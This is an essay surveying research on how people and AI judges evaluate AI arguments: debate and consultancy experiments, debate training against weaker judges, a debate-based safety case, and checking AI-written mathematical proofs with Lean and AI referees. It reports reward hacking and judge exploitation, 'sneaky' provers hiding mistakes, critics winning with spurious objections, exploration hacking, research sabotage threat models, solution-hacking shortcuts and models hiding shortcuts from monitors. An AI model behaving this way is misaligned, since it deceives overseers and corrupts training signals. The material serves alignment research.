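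Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result with assigned viewpoints. According to Carro and colleagues, models with human-like personas in that study judged more accurately than people or models without personas, while Carro's own models were close to human accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how strongly the assigned belief overrides what the model already knows. This is another reason not to treat such a model as a stand-in for a mistaken person.

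These results may still be relevant to how models behave in use. If a developer's instructions contain a false assumption, a model may defend that assumption in a debate even though it would reject it if asked directly.

### Panels of identical models

Carro and colleagues then formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing two copies to hold one general belief and the third to hold the opposite one. After reading the debate, the copies either voted or discussed it. The vote was right 95.5% of the time when the majority had the true belief and 12.1% of the time when it had the false one, so the result depended mostly on which belief more copies had been instructed to hold.

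Discussion led some copies to conform to the majority. Copies in the minority after the debate switched answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to agree on one answer, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Copies with the true belief abandoned a correct minority answer somewhat more often (25.8%) than copies with the false belief abandoned an incorrect one (17.7%). Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive here, which would count against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference could easily be chance. The copies were also only following different instructions, not competing as liars and refuters for a judge's approval.

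The accuracy of panels that had to agree fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after discussion. But the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong, which could account for much of the fall.

Panels that mixed five models did better than panels of identical copies. With seven judges, discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of the identical panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Language models share many errors, so a different model would plausibly correct a judge better than another copy would. However, the researchers also gave members of the mixed panels different demographic descriptions, so the choice of models may not explain all of the improvement. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference in either kind of panel.

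### When being convinced stops being evidence

The consultancy results raise the more general problem that a judge who relies on how well someone argues can learn less from a more persuasive arguer. Suppose a consultant is equally likely to be right or wrong, and convinces her 70% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. If it convinces her, the probability that it is right is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. Now suppose a more persuasive consultant convinces her 95% of the time when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. If this one convinces her, the probability that it is right is only 51%, although she may feel much surer than before.

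As Recchia and colleagues note, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic's more capable models are also more persuasive. Goldman and Brewer warned novices about experts with a polished manner, but a judge who ignores manner and attends only to the arguments could still be misled by a model that can make a good case for either side.

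An equally persuasive opponent should help, but it doesn't remove the problem if some persuasive techniques work better for falsehoods or if the judge already favours one side. Recchia and colleagues point out that a judge may be biased even when nobody has told her the model's answer, because she can guess it. For example, if she generally trusts a model and expects it to deny that it is dangerous, she may favour the debater who argues that it isn't.

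A model can also gain authority by showing its reasoning. Many systems write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before answering, and show users some or all of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this display makes a system look like something that thinks. On their account, people defer to the system when they also believe that it reasons better than they do, since we don't defer to everyone who can think. The steps may give them little basis for that belief, because they can be as unfaithful as a model's other explanations.

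Lack and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they accept that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. Most of their evidence comes from medical research on other kinds of explanation. In one study they cite, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". These participants could apparently have checked the claim, but they doubted their own knowledge because they believed the system was superior. In another study, on skin conditions, explanations made lay people more likely to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice.

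Lack and colleagues conclude that people should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. This might protect someone who takes any orderly explanation as a sign of intelligence, but it would also remove the details that a judge can check. For example, without the debater's reasons, a judge of the supersonic flight question would not have had the chance to remember Concorde.

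## Experiments in which systems are trained to convince the judge

In most debate experiments, the arguers have had no chance to learn what convinces their judge. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, in which the judge's verdict serves as the reward. After each debate, the training algorithm makes the winner's way of arguing a little more likely, so over many thousands of debates the model learns to argue in whatever way convinces the judge.

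Training a system to convince the judge encourages it to produce any sign she uses to tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones answer every objection. Answering every objection then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a judge who starts at even odds should be 80% confident that an argument that does so is sound. If she rewards this sign, training will make it more common, mainly among unsound arguments because they have more room to improve. If the figure for unsound arguments rises to 70% while the figure for sound ones stays at 80%, the ratio falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, and she should be only 53% confident. She can't detect this change from the argument itself, so she may remain 80% confident.

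The ratio falls less when the sign is harder to produce for a false conclusion. A model can argue as fluently for a false conclusion as for a true one. It is much harder to find a verbatim quotation that settles a question about a story in favor of the false answer, because the story may contain no such sentence. A step that the judge checks herself is also hard to fake, but a model can learn which steps she doesn't check.

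Training an opponent on the same verdicts rewards it for exposing faked signs of a sound argument, but also for making sound arguments look bad. Training can therefore make a convincing objection a less reliable sign of a real mistake, in the same way. It is hard to predict without running the experiment whether the judge will become more or less accurate overall.

### Early training experiments

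In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to debate copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, though the consultants were right only half the time.

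At each turn, the model being trained wrote two alternative speeches. The judge's confidence at the end of the debate showed which speech had worked better, and the training made that kind of speech more likely. Nobody told the model which answers were true. Even so, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final version of the debaters than with the first. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

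The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the first version, while the consultant seems to have quoted fewer. The debater's gains also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the consultant was 0.51, apparently because it had learned what convinced one particular judge.

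Refutation, which Irving and colleagues considered central to debate, contributed little. Averaged over all versions, the judge was right 68% of the time after one consultancy and 77% of the time after a debate. When it read speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, it was right 75% of the time. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge reading both sides. Arnesen and colleagues found that single-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates.

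Training rewarded the debaters for quoting, and the result is encouraging evidence about cases where debaters have information the judge lacks. It is weaker evidence about cases where debaters are more skilled than the judge, because the debater was a much smaller model than the judge and its only advantage was being able to read the story.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a larger, more capable model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that would convince a smaller model, the verifier. They call a solution *legible* if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes. The verifier learned from an answer key to predict which solutions were correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role,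 it earned reward for incorrect ones that did. The researchers then retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and repeated the cycle.

The training was meant to make the system complete and sound. It is *complete* if the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and *sound* if the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write. Real models can only approximate these properties.

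A prover trained only to get the right answer became the most accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. Training the prover to convince the verifier as well kept its solutions legible but lost some accuracy, a loss the researchers call the *legibility tax*. As this training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The features that make a solution clear to a small model, or hide a mistake from it, seem to tend to have the same effect on people.

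The verifier resisted the sneaky prover better than the people did because it kept training on the correct answers as the prover improved. Developers can't retrain a verifier this way on questions without known answers.

### A stronger model trained against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues removed the answer key from training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study published in August 2026. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. *Reward hacking* means learning to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted, and it is called judge exploitation when the reward is a judge's approval.

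The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train further. It could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model being trained, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward as solver was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique for the judge to read along with the solution. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. A third version replaced the judge with an answer key, and its results gave a rough upper limit on what the other two versions could achieve.

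The researchers used known answers to measure how well the judge was doing, but not to train the solver or critic in the main comparison. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *c* and *d* the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

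The score is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. A fall in the score during training counted as reward hacking.

For example, suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. After more training, the solver still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 68 of those and 24 of the wrong ones. The solver's reward rises from 69% to 92% although its answers are no more accurate. The coefficient falls to 0.29, and the likelihood ratio of the judge's approval falls from 4.5 to about 1.2.

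Similarly, in the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising and the judge's coefficient kept falling, while the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key.

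Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure makes the two-point gain look too certain, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. There were also few runs, with three of the baseline, four of debate with different settings, and one of the answer-key version.

The plateau probably matters more than the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and the rising reward would make it look as if training was still going well. Slower learning may explain part of the difference between the debate and baseline runs, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver. But slower learning alone wouldn't obviously lead to a higher peak.

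The study also suggests why exploitation is hard to avoid. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning from the answer key carried over to new problems much less well, while learning to please the judge was less affected. Their explanation is that a judge has similar weaknesses from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model that finds a weakness can therefore use it on problems it has never seen.

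Two simpler remedies failed. The judge was even easier to exploit when it chose between two solutions to the same problem than when it assessed one, and asking the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. Comparing two arguments had helped the judge in Arnesen and colleagues' study, but those arguments defended opposite answers. Here the same solver wrote both solutions, and neither had to expose a mistake in the other.

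### Was the judge checking or deferring?

In the critic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges could have done about as well by copying the critic's verdict. That wouldn't have worked here, because by late in training the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, whatever its instructions said. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But conceding earned it no reward when the judge agreed, so it conceded less as training went on.

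An objection from such a critic is almost no evidence that an answer is wrong. If the critic objects to 95% of right answers and 98% of wrong ones, its objection has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03. A judge who deferred to it would have rejected nearly every answer, and the coefficient would have collapsed. The coefficient held steady, so the judge must have been responding to the content of the critiques or to the solution itself.

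The transcripts suggest that it did both. In the debates, the judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step, and it was convinced by critiques that pointed to steps the solver really had skipped. In the baseline, its reasoning became shorter and more superficial as training went on. The debate judge therefore seems to have had some direct justification for its verdicts. However, it could solve two thirds of the problems alone, so its disadvantage was mild.

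Kenton and colleagues next made the judge weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline solver exploited this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, although a reply had not helped the stronger judge. With the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as in the ordinary debates with the stronger judge.

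This is better evidence for the value of an exchange than the earlier experiments provided, but it wasn't the kind of exchange Goldman had in mind. Many of the objections the critic presented to this judge had no basis in the solution, and the solver's replies were partly attempts at persuasion. The replies seem to have drawn the judge's attention back to the mathematics. A judge who counted unanswered objections would have learned very little from these debates.

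Another experiment tested separately whether a critic could learn to recognize correct solutions and whether it could learn to convince the judge. The researchers stopped training the solver and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, a true position may have little advantage if the judge doesn't respond to good reasons for it.

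### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate reduced exploitation by the solver, but the critic could also win by exploiting the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit on critiques, the critic soon won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

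In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton are relatively untroubled by a dishonest critic. They compare it to a defence lawyer whose job is to argue as strongly as possible, whatever the facts. They would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they mostly care whether that answer is correct. They still count exploitation by the critic among the main problems to solve, because limiting it may also suppress real objections.

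A solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge and found that the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but the critic's objections later reduce these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer is still three times as likely to earn reward as a wrong one, so the solver gains by being right. The solver would lose this incentive if the critic made the two rates equal.

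Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the problems used. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, most of which their model could already solve, which is probably why they handicapped it by shortening its reasoning. Both studies found that training can improve the solver, but their findings differ on whether the judge can stay reliable during training.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues report that Gould and colleagues (2026) found critiques useful but gained little from optimising the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results no better than the baseline. Gould and colleagues approximated training by choosing the best of many outputs, which can't produce behaviour that the original model would almost never show. A fixed critic might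 be good enough under this weaker optimisation but fail once the solver has learned to get past it.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against fixed judges. How deeply the models exploited a judge was more closely related to the judge's own ability than to the gap in ability between judge and model, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations. A better judge should help whichever explanation is right.

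### A safety case built on debate

If developers keep only the solver's first answer, users have to infer its reliability from how the system was made. A *safety case* presents this kind of inference as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside the company that built it. The worry is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre. The argument makes four claims:

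1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit during use, because training continues.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

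The training experiments provide some evidence for the first claim. Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of their solver and critic against each other, and neither seemed to improve consistently after about 40% of the training. This result is consistent with a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. The claim requires more than a local equilibrium, because a very different strategy might still do better.

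A model could also prevent training from finding such a strategy through *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding certain highly rewarded strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. In one test by Kenton and colleagues, the solver was instructed to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and the solver's accuracy peaked near the usual level. The researchers consider this a relatively mild test. A model that deliberately avoided right answers during training would give the algorithm fewer of them to reward.

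For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, too large to run, that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each. The safety case has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is nearly always right. The steady judge in the DeepMind study is encouraging, but even at its peak the solver got a quarter of its answers wrong. Many of those errors probably reflect the difficulty of the problems, since training with the answer key still left 23% wrong. They still count as failures of honesty, because the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers.

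The DeepMind study also did not use prover-estimator debate, the form that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. Guan and Hou did train models on that protocol, but without success. None of these training experiments used human judges or tested whether a model can imitate human judges without adding errors. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, because people make systematic mistakes.

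The third claim is riskier than it may sound, because continued training is a safeguard only while the reward is accurate. In the DeepMind baseline, more training made the solver worse. Debate's plateau suggests that more training doesn't have to cause a decline, but the problems came from the same source throughout, and a system in use would get new kinds of questions.

No training experiment has tested the fourth claim, which depends on the setting. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad overall, and sabotage would require 50 bad actions in one run. The average run would have only 10 bad actions, but sabotage could still happen if every fifth run had 50 and the others had none. The case therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how common they are. It also requires that separate runs be unable to coordinate, which is one reason for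 resetting the data centre. Buhl and colleagues accept that the third and fourth claims fail where a few bad actions could do great harm.

They don't think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to safety cases for AI alignment. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides efforts to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but AI researchers have tended to present one as a justification after development ends. The objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which plans for an isolated data centre, regular resets and continued training from the start.

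## Cases from AI systems in use

People who use AI systems for research must often decide what to believe before anyone knows the correct answer, whereas most of the experimenters had an answer key.

The largest public case began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

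About 42% of the main results in the 700 AI mathematical works OpenAI published come with a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers can verify these results much more easily than the rest.

### How a small program checks a long proof

A Lean proof spells out every definition, statement and step in a formal language. As Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a program called the *kernel* then checks the proof. A language model may have found the proof by trial and error, but the kernel still rejects a bad step. The judge therefore has to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect, but not the model.

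In the debate about the bank account, the judge depended on Bob to point out the faulty step. A kernel would check all 1,000 steps, so his ability to find the faulty one wouldn't matter.

This makes it possible to check proofs that nobody could read. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. Liu reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months.

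A judge who accepts a theorem because the kernel accepted its proof still lacks direct justification in Goldman's sense, since she hasn't followed the argument. She infers the theorem's truth from the kernel's reliability. This is much safer than inferring it from the model's reliability, because the kernel performs one well-defined check and has done so on a great many other proofs.

Two Russian summaries of a Financial Times report disagree about whether anyone has confirmed Alpöge's proof. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) reports that it was still being assessed, though some Lean users were already fully confident in it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that researchers had verified it. Anyone with enough computing power can run Lean's kernel, so much of the remaining work is deciding whether the code proves what its author claims.

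### Reading the statement

The kernel accepts a valid proof even when it proves the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the proof would take one line, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. A judge could catch this mistake by reading the definition, without looking at the proof.

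A weaker judge would find it harder to check a research-level statement, because its definitions rest on other definitions that may take years to learn. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, helps because many people have used its definitions in other proofs and would probably have noticed a wrong one. This is indirect evidence that the definitions are right, and it doesn't apply to definitions written for a new proof.

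Epoch AI, a research organisation, assembled a set of 68 open problems with formal statements and had an AI system write 18 of the statements. It says these have passed an initial review, but that its staff aren't Lean experts and errors may remain.

An accepted proof can be a reason to suspect a mistake in the formal statement. Suppose someone writes formal versions of 4,000 open problems, and 5% of them contain a mistake that makes the problem easy. A model proves 90% of the 200 faulty statements but only 10% of the 3,800 sound ones. The kernel then accepts 180 proofs of faulty statements and 380 proofs of sound ones, so nearly a third of the accepted proofs don't solve the intended problem. These numbers are invented, but in general, the harder the real problems are, the more likely it is that an accepted proof relies on a mistake in the statement.

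A statement can also be accurate but narrower than people's descriptions of it. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls it a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Liu points out that the result concerns equations with an outside force and doesn't settle the version without one. A judge who ran the kernel but relied on a news report for the theorem's meaning would think the proof shows more than it does.

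### When the checked proof is not the written one

Even if the formal statement is right, the kernel hasn't checked the paper that people read. In a simple example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a user gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a faulty proof. The proof relied on an incorrect factorization, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and on the claim that both factors were nonnegative, although *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1.

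The user asked for this argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead wrote a valid proof from the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. A judge would have been wrong to treat this as a check on the original proof. An AI system that revises its code until Lean accepts it doesn't need to preserve the original reasoning, and must replace that reasoning if it is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the bound stated in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the proof method differ. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct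 proofs.

The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger lemma in her own work can't rely on Lean for it and has to check the written argument herself.

### Manuscripts without a formal proof

Readers have only the written argument for more than half of the main results in the October release. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

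News reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The difference matters to a judge because if outsiders found the error, the audit had missed it. If OpenAI found it, that is some evidence that its audits work, though it would have been better to find it before publication.

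OpenAI had withdrawn or revised only 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within days, but this figure depends on how closely anyone had read the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven were relevant and said only one had a formal proof.

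Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His forecast is probably sensible for the whole collection, but readers can't use it to identify which manuscripts to doubt.

The writing didn't help either. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told a reporter that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them. Mathematicians presumably gave them more of a chance because of who had sent them. An OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and nine mathematicians had verified that argument. Like Goldman's novice, the experts were using a source's record to decide whether an argument deserved their time.

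One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. If correct, the proof would remove some technical difficulties from the work of a postdoctoral researcher in London. He told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood it, and according to 72news.ru, nobody has verified it yet. If he builds on the result now, he is deferring to the model, even though he specializes in number theory.

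Outsiders can check even less of a later result. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

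### AI systems as referees

A reader who can't assess a manuscript might ask another AI system about it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee reports asking GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the company's high-profile results. According to its answer, at least one was "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit.

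This verdict is hard to interpret. Most claimed proofs of famous conjectures have been wrong, so a model might produce the same verdict for any such manuscript, including a correct one. The verdict would be more useful if it included a specific faulty step, or if we knew how often the model had been right about similar manuscripts.

Liu describes OSVerify, a system that has to name the faulty step in a proof. One agent breaks the proof into parts and suggests possible errors. Another decides whether each error is real and how serious it is. The system found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

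This is close to what debate is supposed to achieve. The experts didn't have to trust OSVerify, because they could check the step it named themselves. A non-expert probably couldn't have done this, since understanding even one step in these papers requires specialist knowledge.

Another of Liu's examples shows that an AI referee's failure to find an error can be very weak evidence that a proof is correct. Liu and two collaborators had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked an early draft in a total of twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify then found one, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 cases. More likely, the error was of a kind that all of these systems tend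 to overlook when simply asked to review a paper.

OSVerify misses errors too. In a test on proofs for research-level problems, a version built on a deliberately weak model rejected 58% of the invalid proofs and at most 5% of the valid ones. If a judge thinks a proof is as likely to be valid as invalid, and this version passes it, she should be only about 69% confident that it is valid (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.42)).

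### Right answers by shortcuts

Some questions have short answers that anyone can check against a key, and models build track records on them. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* how often a correct answer came from the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They call it *solution hacking* when a model replaces an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching numerically for a value it should have derived.

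In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tried primes near that value until a set of six gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six together proves that the answer is right. A judge who only wants the answer can do that multiplication herself, without knowing how the model found the primes.

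To measure hacking, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, without seeing an earlier AI auditor's verdict. The majority vote of three language models, none of which could vote on its own solutions, matched the experts' labels on 75.4% of the solutions.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of the solutions. This is only modestly better than the 65% it would have reached by passing everything, since the experts called 190 solutions clean and 103 hacked. The panel wrongly flagged 32 of the clean solutions and missed 40 of the hacked ones, so about a fifth of the 198 solutions it passed were hacks. It caught 76% of the hacks in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry. Some of the disagreements may be the experts' mistakes, since only one expert labelled each solution.

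The panel's verdicts change which model ranks first. On the main set of problems, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 48.1%, followed by Kimi K3 at 46.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.0%. If we count only the correct answers that the panel didn't flag, Kimi K3 comes first with 41.7%, followed by Gemini with 40.4% and GPT-5.5 with 38.0%. Hacking was more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts.

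A track record that includes shortcuts is still good evidence about similar questions, where the same shortcuts would work, but it is worse evidence about questions that nobody can check. Searching for six primes works because the model can test whether it has found the right ones, and an open research question may offer no such test. The record therefore overstates the model's ability most on questions where a judge has little other evidence.

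Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding shortcuts and letting the models give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on a hard set of problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy counting only answers without a flagged shortcut fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so by the panel's count, more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

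A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the shortcut. One model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", and then proposed an answer. Such remarks help a judge only as long as models keep writing them. Ren and colleagues warn that a model forbidden to take shortcuts may hide the ones it takes if it isn't also allowed to give up.

### The failures nobody has seen

We can't estimate from these cases how often a judge should believe a system, because OpenAI chose which manuscripts to publish. Sutherland has called on the company to also release the problems its model failed to solve. Readers would also need to know how many wrong proofs the company discarded. If the model wrote 400 proofs and staff discarded 30, the published proofs are good mostly because of the model, but if it wrote 3,000 and staff discarded most of them, the quality of the published proofs depends on how well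 staff spotted errors.

Much of the information about the release also comes from OpenAI. The company said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but it published neither the prompts nor the model. Sutherland thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until others can repeat the result. Lean can't verify it, because the kernel checks a theorem and not how someone arrived at it.

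Engadget reports that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group hasn't endorsed them. A novice who relied on Engadget's report would think independent experts had vouched for the whole collection.

The other researchers also have interests in the systems they studied. Liu helped develop some of the systems he describes. He also presents selected comparisons, so his examples show that OSVerify can find errors other systems miss, but not how often it does. Ren and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.7-Max was one of the models they audited.

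None of the mathematical cases has a comparison group either. Experts confirmed the errors OSVerify found in eleven preprints, but we do not know how many errors they would have found in the same time without it.

Mathematicians could run a controlled experiment on a random sample of the manuscripts that still lack formal proofs. One group of reviewers would assess each manuscript unaided, another would assess it with an AI referee, and all of them would record their confidence. Later attempts to formalise the results would show which reviewers had been right about many of the theorems. Scoring would need care, because a theorem can be proved in Lean even if its written argument was wrong, and a failed attempt at a Lean proof doesn't show that the theorem is false.
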